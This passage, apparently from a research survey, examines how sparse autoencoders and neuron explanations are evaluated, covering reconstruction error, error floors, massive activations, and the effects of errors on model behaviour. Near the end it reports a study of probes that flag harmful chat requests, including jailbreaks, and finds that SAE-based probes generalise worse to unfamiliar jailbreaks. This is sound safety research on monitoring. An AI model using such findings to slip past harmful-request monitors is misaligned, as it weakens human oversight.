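The study compared five explanation methods on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers, allowing each method one concept per neuron. Linear Explanations, which fits the whole range of activations, had the highest average correlation, 0.21. CLIP-Dissect followed with 0.15, and two methods that use large language models to describe neurons got 0.11 and 0.10. Oikarinen and colleagues think those two did poorly partly because they focus on the strongest activations and produce descriptions too specific for the weaker ones.

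Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect is less certain than it appears. The method learned its concepts from SigLIP, which also supplied the starting probabilities for interpreting the ratings. When *Beyond Top Activations* replaced these with one fixed probability for every image, the difference between the two methods was no longer statistically significant in either classifier.

Even the best correlation was low, which suggests that one concept rarely describes a whole neuron. In an evaluation that used SigLIP in place of people, allowing Linear Explanations several concepts per neuron raised its correlation from 0.24 to 0.38 in ResNet-50. So a sound score can rise when an explanation includes more of what a neuron does, at least when the additions are common enough. But more concepts alone are not enough. La Rosa and colleagues' method used up to 15 concepts spread over five activation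 ranges and reached only 0.15, probably because its list of concepts lacks the animal species that these neurons respond to.

### Automatic scores that sample every level

For SAE features, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) uses yes-or-no questions instead of predictions of exact activations. In its detection score, a language model uses an explanation to predict whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. In a variant called fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model predicts whether the feature is active on them. Both need much less output than simulation does, so researchers can test more of the activation range. EleutherAI draws five passages from each tenth of the range and adds twenty random passages on which the feature is inactive.

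A yes-or-no score counts a weak activation as much as a strong one. This would fix the problem with the cats, since "pet" would again score higher than "dog", but it would also count noise at the bottom of the range as much as a strong activation. The same difficulty arises in writing the explanations. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations written from only the top examples were often concise and specific but did not cover the whole distribution, while those written from examples in every tenth of the range could be too broad to mean much.

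Some recent work samples the range in a similar way. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) scores each feature on up to 50 activating passages, drawn from all four quarters of its nonzero activations, and 50 random inactive ones. It also uses harder inactive passages, on which a similar feature is active. These should help expose explanations that are too broad. Other recent evaluations still leave out weaker activations. In the human evaluation in *SAEExplainer* (2026), annotators choose between one text with a high activation and one with none. *ScopeSAE* (2026) uses a language model to rate each feature from its top-activating contexts alone.

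Scores for single features are also very noisy. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 SAE features from each of two language models, then repeated the scoring with different random draws of activating examples. For three of the four scores they tested, including detection and simulation, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Average scores were much more stable, so a researcher who looked only at averages would miss this noise.

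### When the missing function is rare

Even a sound score, calculated without noise on a whole dataset, gives very little weight to a rare function. Suppose an SAE feature is active on 10,000 of 10 million tokens. Of these active tokens, 9,990 are names of French places and ten belong to an unrelated second function. The explanation "French places" matches exactly the 9,990.

- Precision is 1, and recall and IoU are both 9,990 ÷ 10,000 = 0.999.
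- Correlation is 0.9995 if the feature is equally active on all 10,000 tokens.
- If the second function's activations are only a quarter as strong, correlation rises to 0.99997.

Another explanation that included the second function but missed 100 of the French places at random would also have a precision of 1, with a recall of 0.99. It would score lower than the first explanation on recall, IoU and correlation, but most people worried about rare failures would still prefer it.

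In practice, researchers score a sample. If they draw 50 of the 10,000 active tokens at random, the sample has about a 5 percent chance of including any of the ten. Drawing equally from each activation quartile doesn't improve the odds, because each quartile holds the same number of tokens. If one of the ten were drawn, recall in the sample would be 0.98, which is easy to dismiss as an error by the scoring model.

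Importance sampling doesn't solve this problem either. Suppose a neuron is equally active on 50 images of lizards and ten of teapots, out of 50,000, and inactive on the rest. If the explanation is "lizard" and SigLIP recognizes lizards perfectly, the guided draws go almost entirely to images that contain lizards. Each draw has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being a teapot, the same as in uniform sampling, so a study that rates 180 images has less than a 4 percent chance of including one. The method is designed to estimate the correlation accurately, and the teapots hardly affect the correlation.

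*Beyond Top Activations* also tried choosing images by the square of the neuron's standardized activation, ignoring the explanation. This method estimated correlation less accurately than SigLIP's guidance, but much better than uniform sampling. In the lizard example, however, it would include about 24 teapots among the 180 images, and about two even if the neuron's response to teapots were only a quarter as strong. This would help only if the dataset contained teapots and someone looked at the individual mismatches, since the overall score would still be close to perfect.

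## How much of a model's internal state do sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct?

SAEs often fail to reconstruct a substantial part of a layer's activations. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan measured the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) for 44 publicly released SAEs trained on language models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and found that it ranged from 5 to 42 percent. The missing part could be features that the SAE never learned, structure that it cannot represent, or noise. An SAE with a low FVU can still reconstruct most directions poorly, because in some models a single direction holds almost all the variance.

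### Where the weak activity goes

An SAE has an encoder, which turns a layer's activations h into a longer list z of feature activations, and a decoder, which turns z back into an approximation ĥ:

z = σ(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

In one middle-sized model, h has 3,584 entries and z has at least 16,000. Each row of W_enc measures how strongly one feature seems to be present, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. The two b terms are learned offsets. The function σ determines which features count as active, so most weak activity disappears there. Three versions are common:

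- ReLU is the standard version. Its training penalty, proportional to the sum of z, pushes weak activations to zero and also shrinks strong ones.
- TopK keeps only the k largest values, so it needs no penalty.
- JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold. It sets any value that doesn't exceed the threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. The training penalty depends on how many features are active.

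Suppose the encoder gives five features the values 6, 4, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.3 on one token, and 0, 0, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.7 on another. TopK with k = 2 keeps only the two largest values, so it drops the fourth feature's 0.9 on the first token and keeps it on the second, where it is the largest. JumpReLU with every threshold set to 1 drops the 0.9 on both tokens. A TopK explanation is therefore most likely to omit a weak feature when it occurs alongside strong ones, while a JumpReLU explanation omits it whenever its value falls below the threshold.

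In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) count the loss of small activations as an advantage of TopK, because the remaining examples of a feature are more consistent in meaning. This fits the evidence that labels are least accurate near the bottom of the activation range. But losing small activations is only one source of error. The SAE also has no entry in z for a feature it never learned, and it can get the strength or direction of a learned feature slightly wrong.

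### An error floor

Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 16 million features on a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. The error fell as a power law in the number of features, n, but the curve fitted much better when they added a constant:

FVU ≈ A(k) × n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

Here k is the number of active features, and B(k) is the floor that the error approaches as n grows. With the constants Gao and colleagues fitted, the floor is about 0.20 for k = 32 and 0.18 for k = 128. For k = 32, α is about 0.16, so halving the part of the error above the floor takes about 70 times as many features.

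The researchers hadn't expected a floor on the reconstruction error. One explanation they offered is that activations contain some structure that isn't a sum of a few features, or in the extreme case plain noise, which a dictionary of directions can barely compress.

The floor is an extrapolation and can't be a strict limit because, as Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely wide SAE with a direction for every possible activation would have no error. The constant B therefore describes how SAEs of practical sizes behave, and doesn't prove that some part of the activations is impossible to capture.

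More recent work suggests a cause other than noise. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) fitted the scaling law separately at all 68 layers of two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 SAEs from the public collection Gemma Scope. In the 9B model, the error rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle, dipped and then rose sharply at the end, so a result from one layer is a poor guide to the others.

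Zaher and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Some concepts seem to form curved shapes in activation space, such as the circles that earlier research found for concepts that repeat in a cycle. An SAE has to approximate such a curve with a few straight directions, which leaves a gap wherever the curve bends away from them. They measured each layer's curvature and its intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent ways an activation can vary locally.

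Only six layers, three in each of two models, had SAEs of enough different sizes to estimate a floor. Within each model, the floor was higher at layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension. This is weak evidence because there are so few layers and the two properties tend to rise together. To separate them, Zaher and colleagues trained SAEs on 150 artificial datasets in which dimension and curvature varied independently. In the datasets with at least seven dimensions, curvature alone accounted for 51 percent of the variation in error at the largest SAE size, and dimension alone for 23 percent. The SAEs reconstructed datasets with zero curvature almost perfectly.

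So an apparent floor can arise without noise in the data. If curvature causes the floor in real models too, part of the error is information about features that the SAE represents only roughly.

Zaher and colleagues discarded the 5 percent of tokens with the highest relative errors and the 5 percent with the lowest before averaging, because a few very large errors dominated the average. This is sensible for comparing layers, and some of the discarded tokens are extreme only because their activations are unusually small. But it also removes the tokens that the SAE reconstructs worst, which anyone looking for rare failures would want to examine first.

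### What the error consists of

The most detailed study of reconstruction error is *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* by Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024). They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through the models and discarded roughly the first 200 tokens of each, which are easier to reconstruct, leaving about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

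They first predicted the size of the error, measured as its squared length. A weighted sum of the entries of h explained between 70 and 95 percent of the variance. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity or the number of active features, did much worse except in the first few layers.

Missing features would explain why a regression on h can predict the squared length of the SAE's error. Suppose an SAE lacks two features with perpendicular directions, whose strengths are always 2 and 3 when present. If both are present, the error's squared length is 2² + 3² = 13. A regression can get the same number by measuring h along each direction and weighting the measurements by 2 and 3, since 2 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 13. If only the weaker feature is present, both calculations give 4. Real features vary in strength and overlap a little, so the prediction is less exact. If the error were noise unrelated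 to h, the regression could not predict its size.

Engels and colleagues then used a linear map to predict the error vector, h − ĥ, from h. The map predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the error's variance, depending on the SAE, with the lowest figures for SAEs that had more features or allowed more of them to be active. The predicted error had a cosine of about 0.5 with h. If the map were only scaling up the reconstructions, which SAEs make too small (by about 10 percent in Gemma Scope), the two vectors would point in almost the same direction and the cosine would be close to 1.

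They call the predicted part of the error linear and the remainder nonlinear. In the middle layers they examined, the total error fell as the SAEs got larger, but the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant for a given number of active features. At other layers the nonlinear part fell somewhat, although there were too few SAEs to be sure. They then divided the error into three parts by extending the trends to larger SAEs.

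Some invented numbers show how the division works. Suppose an SAE has an FVU of 0.30 and the linear map predicts half of the error, leaving 0.15 as nonlinear. A larger SAE has an FVU of 0.22, of which the map predicts 32 percent, again leaving 0.15. If the total appears to level off at 0.18, the smaller SAE's error consists of:

- 0.12 from absent features, which a large enough SAE would learn (0.30 − 0.18);
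- 0.03 of linear error that would remain at any size (0.18 − 0.15);
- 0.15 of nonlinear error.

Engels and colleagues suggest that the remaining linear error comes from a dense component of h, meaning a part that isn't a sum of a few features. They think most of the nonlinear error comes from mistakes the SAE introduces, such as slightly wrong strengths and directions for the features it did learn.

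To test this, they treated an SAE's output as if it were the network's real activations, so they knew every feature in it. They then removed features and added known amounts of noise, either to the input to imitate a dense component or to the output to imitate the SAE's mistakes. Their estimates correlated at 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts of added noise. But the method failed on data made from random directions, so it depends on real features being arranged much as SAE features are.

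Other comparisons showed only modest differences between the two kinds of error. An SAE trained on the linear part of the error explained 46 percent of its variance, while one trained on the nonlinear part explained 41 percent. The second SAE's features also scored about five percentage points lower on automatic interpretability. These results suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer missing features, but it is hard to dismiss as noise when an SAE can explain that much of its variance.

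Engels and colleagues also tried a slower algorithm that searches for a better combination of active features from the same dictionary. It lowered the total FVU by only 3 to 5 percent and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. If nonlinear error consists mostly of the SAE's own mistakes, those mistakes must be largely in the learned directions, because choosing features and strengths more carefully did not remove them.

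*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) gives independent support for the idea that linear error contains missing features. It applied the same analysis to Gemma 2 9B SAEs trained only on clinical text. Their errors were smaller and harder to predict linearly than those of Gemma Scope's general-purpose SAEs, as one would expect if the clinical SAEs had learned clinical features that the general ones lacked. An SAE trained on a broad mixture of text can therefore miss features of a specialized subject even though the network represents them.

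Engels and colleagues also compared the errors of different-sized SAEs on the same layer of Gemma 2 9B, token by token. They predicted the larger SAE's error on each token by multiplying the smaller SAE's squared error by a constant that was the same for every token. The predictions were accurate overall, though less so when the sizes were far apart. The larger SAEs therefore did badly on mostly the same tokens as the smaller ones. On a sample of 100 tokens, the linear part of the error shrank as the SAEs grew, while the nonlinear part stayed mostly constant for each token.

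This means that a bigger SAE is unlikely to fix the errors on the tokens that a smaller one reconstructs worst. It also lets researchers find, with little compute, the tokens on which a large SAE's explanation will be least complete. Finding out whether the network does anything unusual on those tokens requires measuring its output.

### When one direction holds most of the variance

All these percentages are shares of variance, which depends on squared distances from the mean, so a few extreme activations can count for more than everything else combined. Language models routinely produce such activations. On a small share of tokens, often including the first one in a text, a few entries of h take enormous values, which researchers call massive activations. These values are mostly independent of the text's content, and they cause later tokens to attend to the positions where they occur.

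Massive activations all lie along roughly the same direction, which becomes the layer's first principal component (PC1), the direction along which activations vary most. In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied, PC1 accounted for between 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance. They call the variance in all other directions "content".

The effect on FVU follows from Pythagoras's theorem. An error vector has one part along PC1 and another perpendicular to it, and their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the whole. The same is true of an activation's distance from the mean. If E is the average squared error, V is the variance, and w₁ is PC1's share of the variance, then:

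FVU_total = (E_PC1 + E_content) ÷ V

= (V_PC1 ÷ V) × (E_PC1 ÷ V_PC1) + (V_content ÷ V) × (E_content ÷ V_content)

= w₁ × FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) × FVU_content

For example, suppose the total variance is 1,000, with 990 along PC1 and the other 10 in the directions that carry content. The SAE's average squared error is 1 along PC1 and 3 in the other directions. Its FVU is then about 0.001 along PC1 and 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3 for content, but the total FVU is (1 + 3) ÷ 1,000 = 0.004. A researcher would report that the SAE explains 99.6 percent of the variance, although it misses 30 percent of the content variance.

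In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, less than 0.3 percent of the error was along PC1, so the first term is almost zero. The content FVU is approximately the total FVU multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − w₁), which they call the dominance factor. In Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ is 0.99888 and the factor is about 890. The SAEs had a total FVU of 0.00037, so they explained 99.96 percent of the variance but missed 33 percent of the content.

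| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.4% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.8% | 25.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.9% | 22.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% |

The Qwen SAEs look the best in the table by total FVU and the Gemma-2-9B SAEs the worst, but the Qwen SAEs have the worst content FVU. These SAEs were fairly small, with four times as many features as the layer has dimensions, so the content figures are not a limit on what SAEs can achieve. Even a much larger SAE could still have a misleading total FVU.

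### Important features that don't recur

PC1 also distorts judgments about which features matter. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on the same activations, changing only the random starting point and, in most experiments, the order of the data. They ranked each SAE's features by how much the language model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. They counted a feature as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a feature in another SAE.

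In GPT-2, the most important features were less likely than randomly chosen ones to have a match in another run. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. Four other models showed a similar pattern.

The reason is that an SAE can rebuild a single strong direction in many equally good ways. Suppose an activation has a strength of 100 along PC1. One feature that points exactly along PC1 can rebuild it with an activation of 100. Two features tilted 60 degrees away from PC1 on opposite sides can also do it:

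1. Each feature has an activation of 100 and contributes 100 × cos 60° = 50 along PC1.
2. Each also contributes 100 × sin 60° ≈ 87 sideways, in opposite directions.
3. The sideways parts cancel, leaving exactly 100 along PC1.

Another run could tilt its pair in a different sideways direction, perpendicular to the first. Each feature in one pair would then have a cosine of 0.25 with each feature in the other, far below 0.7, even though both pairs rebuild the activation perfectly. Delisle and Tan call such features tiles. They found between 38 and 106 in each model, about 1 percent of all active features.

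Tiles look important because removing one spoils the cancellation. In the example, setting one feature to zero leaves a sideways error of 87 that was never part of the network's activation. To test whether this happens in practice, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature that was perpendicular to PC1. In four models, including GPT-2 and Qwen, this did 88 to 100 percent as much damage as removing the whole feature. Most of the measured importance therefore came from how the SAE had divided up PC1, and a large ablation effect was poor evidence that the network itself used the feature.

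*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, makes the more general point that an SAE can reconstruct activations successfully without identifying the underlying directions. Here, the TopK training rule makes the problem worse because it limits how many features are active but not how strongly they activate, so it does not favor the single aligned feature. A penalty on the sum of activations does, because the tilted pair needs a total of 200 and the aligned feature needs only 100. When Delisle and Tan added a small penalty of this kind in GPT-2, the share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 6 to 95 percent, while reconstruction and sparsity changed by less than 1 percent.

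As another remedy, Delisle and Tan subtract each activation's component along PC1, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back to the SAE's output. The language model still receives the strong signal it depends on, but the SAE no longer has to reconstruct it. In the models where top features had recurred less often than average, the share of top features that recurred rose from 4–40 percent to 73–99.5 percent.

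Removing PC1 also improved the reconstruction of content. On tokens with massive activations, the standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen used about 63 of their 64 active features on directions partly aligned with PC1. This is an extreme case of the TopK problem, since one strong signal took nearly all the places, leaving almost none for weaker features. Removing PC1 cut Qwen's content FVU from 33 to 22 percent, but the relative improvement in the other models was only 1 to 5 percent, so most of their missing content had some other cause.

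Researchers can also correct the ranking without retraining by leaving out any feature noticeably aligned with PC1. Delisle and Tan tested whether this picks more useful features by editing five at a time to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are". In Pythia-1.4B, edits to features from the original top 50 never succeeded. Edits to features from the corrected top 50 succeeded in 32 percent of cases, even though ablating those features individually had much smaller effects.

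### Models and SAEs that are little affected

Gemma 2 is the main exception. Its top features already recurred in 87 to 92 percent of comparisons, and removing PC1 changed little. Removing PC1 also had no effect on the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, because PC1 holds only 11 percent of the variance there.

In other models, PC1's share of the variance depends mostly on which tokens are included. Leaving out the first token of each text reduces that share from about 97 percent to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and to 4 percent in GPT-2, but it stays at 99.7 percent in Qwen. Engels and colleagues studied Gemma and Llama models and skipped the early tokens, so PC1 probably had little influence on their results.

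Scaling every activation to the same length also helps, because a massive activation then counts no more than any other. Gao and colleagues do this before both training and scoring. For one of their released GPT-2 SAEs, the content FVU is only 1.03 times the total FVU on this scale, compared with 10.9 times in the original units. Massive activations are therefore unlikely to cause their error floor. The typical ratio is also close to 1 for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama, but about 2 for the newer Gemma Scope 2.

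The ratio is about 99 for Qwen Scope, whose developers excluded extreme activations from the training data. Delisle and Tan tested one of these SAEs, from an early layer. It failed to explain 24 percent of the variance when they excluded the most extreme 0.8 percent of activations, and 102 percent when they included them, which is slightly worse than always guessing the mean. So an SAE can have an ordinary score on more than 99 percent of tokens and fail completely on the rest. These particular failures are easy to find because the activations are so large.

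## Does the unreconstructed part affect what the model does?

The unreconstructed part usually affects what the model does. When researchers pass an SAE's reconstruction to the later layers in place of the real activation, the model's predictions generally get worse, although in one recent experiment they improved. The size of the drop doesn't reliably indicate its cause.

### The replacement test

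The standard test has three steps:

1. Run the model on some text up to the SAE's layer, and compute the reconstruction ĥ from the activation h.
2. Put ĥ in place of h and let the remaining layers run as usual.
3. Measure how much the loss rises.

Researchers often report the result as "loss recovered", for which *Resurrecting the Salmon* gives the formula:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_original) ÷ (L_zero − L_original)

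Here L_zero is the loss when zeros replace the activation. A perfect SAE scores 100 percent, and one that always outputs zeros scores 0.

This scale makes SAEs look better than they are, because zeroing a whole layer ruins the model. Suppose the loss is normally 2 nats, rises to 9 when the layer is zeroed, and is 2.1 with the SAE's reconstruction. The SAE has recovered 1 − 0.1 ÷ 7 = 98.6 percent of the loss, although 0.1 nats can be a lot for a large model. *Resurrecting the Salmon* cites Gao and colleagues' finding that GPT-4, when run with reconstructions from their largest SAE, predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

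The loss can rise because the reconstruction lacks something that the later layers use, or because the SAE added something that was not in h. If h has no component in some direction and ĥ has a component of 0.5 in that direction, the later layers receive a false signal, which could raise the loss even if the SAE had left nothing out.

### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

A rise in loss is hard to interpret without a comparison. In 2024, the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee compared SAE errors with random changes of the same length. Engels and colleagues recount that the SAE errors raised the loss more, and that Gurnee called them "pathological". One possible explanation was that SAEs tend to drop what the model needs most.

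Two follow-up studies, by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim, used a different baseline. They changed the activation in the direction of the difference between two randomly chosen real activations. Compared with these changes, SAE errors were no longer unusually harmful.

Geometry probably explains the discrepancy. Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions, but real activations vary along only 100 of them and the later layers respond only to those 100. A random change spreads its squared length evenly over all the dimensions, so on average only a tenth of it falls where it can have an effect. The difference between two real activations lies within the 100 dimensions, and so does the error of an SAE that has learned to imitate real activations. The error therefore has ten times as much squared length in those dimensions as a random change of the same size, even if the SAE has dropped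 nothing especially important.

So SAE errors seem to do about as much damage as other realistic changes of the same size. Engels and colleagues also tested whether some of the error is harmless. In Gemma 2 9B, they added the linear and nonlinear parts of the error back to the reconstruction one at a time and measured how much of the lost performance returned. Each part restored roughly the share its size predicted, though the linear part may have restored slightly more.

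The nonlinear part therefore affects what the later layers compute. But if it consists mostly of the SAE's mistakes, as the researchers think, adding it back mainly repairs damage the SAE caused, which would be little evidence about whether the explanation omitted anything the model uses.

### Explained variance is a poor guide to behavior

In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) found a clear case where an SAE that explained more variance did not preserve behavior better, so the damage depends on more than the size of the error. Each layer of a language model mostly passes on information from earlier layers, so SAEs trained separately on several layers relearn much of the same information. ReSAE fits a linear map that predicts one layer's activation from an earlier layer's, then trains an SAE on whatever the map fails to predict. It rebuilds the later activation by applying the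 map to the rebuilt earlier one and adding the SAE's output.

In Pythia-1.4B, ReSAEs explained less of the variance than ordinary SAEs did (78 to 86 percent, compared with 82 to 90 percent). But when Poduval and colleagues replaced the activations at four layers with reconstructions of the original activations, the model's loss was lower with ReSAEs than with ordinary SAEs at every sparsity level they tried. With 320 active features per layer, the loss with ReSAEs was 2.398 nats, compared with 2.260 for the unmodified model.

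They also ran a harder test, in which each SAE receives activations that earlier replacements have already altered. In Pythia, ordinary SAEs did better when very few features were active, and ReSAEs overtook them at 160 features per layer. In Gemma 2 9B, ReSAEs did better in every comparison. With four to seven layers replaced, ReSAEs raised the loss by 0.74 to 1.09 nats, while ordinary SAEs raised it by 1.59 to 2.37.

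Even the smaller increase means that the probability of the correct token typically fell by a factor of two to three. When the same ReSAEs received the original activations, the loss rose by only 0.03 to 0.06 nats. Most of the damage therefore came from errors building up as each SAE worked on inputs that the previous ones had distorted. An error that looks harmless at one layer may still matter in an explanation of the whole model.

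The comparison slightly favors ReSAEs, because each later reconstruction also draws on the features that were active at earlier layers. ReSAEs were also usually worse in a Pythia test of whether removing features could eliminate a misleading cue without harming the main task. Still, the results show that a reconstruction can explain more of the variance yet preserve the model's behavior less well. Variance weights a direction by how much activations vary along it, and the later layers may rely heavily on directions with little variation. The single dominant direction that makes some SAEs look nearly perfect is an extreme example of the same problem.

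Explained variance is also a poor guide to whether an SAE's features can predict the effects of changing the model. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested whether the effects of individual features add up. For example, removing one feature might lower an output score by 2, and removing another might lower it by 1. If one is a backup for the other, removing both could lower the score by 6 instead of 3.

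For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features, removed several hundred random combinations of them and recorded the model's responses. They then fitted a sum of individual feature effects to the responses for some combinations and used it to predict the responses for the rest. In one experiment, they used three tasks to compare six SAEs trained at the same point in Gemma-3 1B, and counted how often the sum wrongly predicted whether removing a combination would raise or lower the score. The rank correlation between this error rate and FVU was between −0.11 and −0.01, so prompts with poor reconstructions had no more of these errors than prompts with good ones. A direct measure of how far the effects failed to add up correlated much more strongly with the error rate, at between 0.27 and 0.43.

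Ma and colleagues left the reconstruction error in place throughout, so they did not measure its effect. Their results show that interactions between the features an explanation keeps can also make it wrong, though these interactions were usually minor. Across 18 model-task pairs, the predicted and actual rankings of feature combinations had an average correlation of 0.98.

The sums worked much less well when the researchers added features to the model instead of removing active ones. With 16 steering directions that other researchers had published for Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation was only 0.59. Including the effects of pairs raised it to 0.78. Adding several directions at once may put the model in states that it rarely reaches by itself, where the effects of single features are less informative.

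### When dropping the remainder helps

If the remainder were mostly interference, removing it might improve the model's predictions. *ScopeSAE* reports such an improvement in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model. For each token, the method finds which of nine middle layers matters most for predicting the next token. It then trains a single SAE on activations from the selected layers.

With 64 active features, using the reconstructions lowered the loss by 0.20 nats, while using those from a standard TopK SAE raised it by 0.10. The method selects layers using the token that actually comes next, but the improvement was about the same when the researchers used the model's own top prediction instead. This suggests that access to the correct token doesn't explain the improvement.

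To see what the SAE had removed, they split the error on each token into two parts. One lay along the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the activation would raise the probability of the correct token fastest. The other was perpendicular to the gradient. They then added each part back to the reconstruction:

| Activation passed to the later layers | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
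| Reconstruction | 3.778 |
| Reconstruction plus the part along the gradient | 3.667 |
| Reconstruction plus the perpendicular part | 4.108 |

Leaving out the perpendicular part improved the prediction by 0.33 nats, and leaving out the part along the gradient worsened it by 0.11. The difference, 0.22, is close to the overall improvement. A very small change perpendicular to the gradient would hardly affect the prediction, so the perpendicular part must be large enough to have effects that the gradient does not capture.

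This is good evidence that the model would predict text better without most of the remainder, but the reconstruction is not a more faithful description of the model. With the reconstruction, the model's output probabilities were about 4.5 times as far from the original's as they were with the TopK SAE, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. When the researchers retrained the SAE's decoder to match the original outputs, the divergence fell by 80 percent, but the model no longer predicted text better than the original, and its loss was 0.07 nats higher.

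If interference causes a rare failure in the original model, a reconstruction without the interference may give the right answer on the same input. A researcher who studied only the reconstruction would then miss the failure.

### Rare concepts

An SAE is most likely to lack features for rare concepts, and a test on ordinary text gives those concepts little weight. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) cite an earlier estimate that an SAE might need a billion features to reliably capture a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. They propose training SAEs on narrower subjects instead. They start with a small sample of text on a subject such as physics, search a large general collection for similar passages, and continue training a general SAE on those passages.

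They also tried replacing the average training loss with a "tilted" one:

tilted loss = (1 ÷ t) × ln(average of e^(t × loss))

As t increases, the tilted loss approaches the largest loss in the batch. If the losses on four examples are 1, 1, 1 and 5, their average is 2, but the tilted loss with t = 10 is about 4.9. Training therefore concentrates on the examples with the largest losses. In a tiny language model, an SAE trained this way had a slightly higher average error but a lower maximum error, and it reconstructed rare tokens more accurately.

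Muhamed and colleagues also tested whether missing features affect behavior. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, and it came to rely on gender. They then removed the SAE features that contributed most to this reliance and tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women from each profession. They did this with a general SAE, a specialized one, and a version of the general SAE with only an eighth of its features, testing this smaller version before and after specialized training.

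| SAE used to remove gender | Overall accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group | Worst group after retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 24.4% | – |
| General | 88.5% | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialized | 90.2% | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| Reduced general | 80.5% | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Reduced, then specialized | 89.6% | 78.8% | 88.5% |

Accuracy with the specialized SAE was only 1.7 points higher overall than with the general one, but 12.5 points higher in the worst group. Muhamed and colleagues attribute this to extra features that capture some of what the general SAE left in its error. Retraining the classifier almost eliminated the difference between the two full-sized SAEs. It helped much less with the reduced SAE, whose missing features continued to lower accuracy in the worst group.

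The experiment used a very small model, and the researchers chose which features to remove using labeled examples from the balanced test population. Someone looking for an unknown bias would not have those labels. Still, in this case the features missing from the SAE made little difference on average but a large difference to one group.

The clinical SAEs in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, showed a similar benefit. They explained roughly 15 to 20 percent more variance than general-purpose SAEs and recovered more of the loss. The better loss recovery suggests that the general SAEs had missed something the model uses on medical text. However, some of the advantage may come from the format, because the researchers put all the questions into a uniform structure that a specialized SAE could learn easily.

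### Familiar and unfamiliar requests

An SAE can also seem to preserve all the relevant information until the inputs change. In a Google DeepMind research update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect when a user was asking a chat model for help with something harmful. Some of the training requests included jailbreaks, which are text designed to get around a model's refusals. The researchers tested the probes on similar requests and on requests from other sources that used different jailbreaks.

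A linear probe on the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B's chat version was almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar requests. A probe trained on SAE reconstructions instead scored only 0.0018 lower on the familiar requests but 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data reduced the larger gap only to 0.039.

These scores are presumably AUCs, like the others in the study. If so, the probe on the reconstructions ranked a harmless request above a harmful one about 5 percent of the time on the unfamiliar set, compared with 0.1 percent or less for the probe on the raw activations. On familiar requests alone, the SAE would have seemed to lose almost nothing.

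One possible explanation is that the SAE dropped information that identifies harmful requests across many kinds of jailbreak. Another is that the information is still in the reconstruction, but the probe learned to rely on something else that worked equally well in training. Neither explanation would show that the model itself uses this information, for example to decide whether to refuse.

The study also tested probes that used only a few SAE features. With five or more features, they were nearly perfect on familiar requests, but they too did worse on unfamiliar ones. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that this was not a good test of whether SAEs decompose activations completely, because even with a perfect SAE, a probe limited to a few features might not generalize better than an ordinary one. This objection applies less to the comparison of raw activations with reconstructions,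 because the probes in that comparison were not limited to a few features.

### Error nodes

Error nodes avoid the damage that replacement causes by putting the missing part back. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used them to trace circuits in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the method introduced in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, with 30 million features that take the place of the model's neurons. For each prompt, the error nodes add the difference between the transcoder's output and the real activations. The researchers also fixed the attention heads to move information as they had in the original model. The combined model then matches the original on that prompt, and researchers can graph how its features influence one another and the answer.

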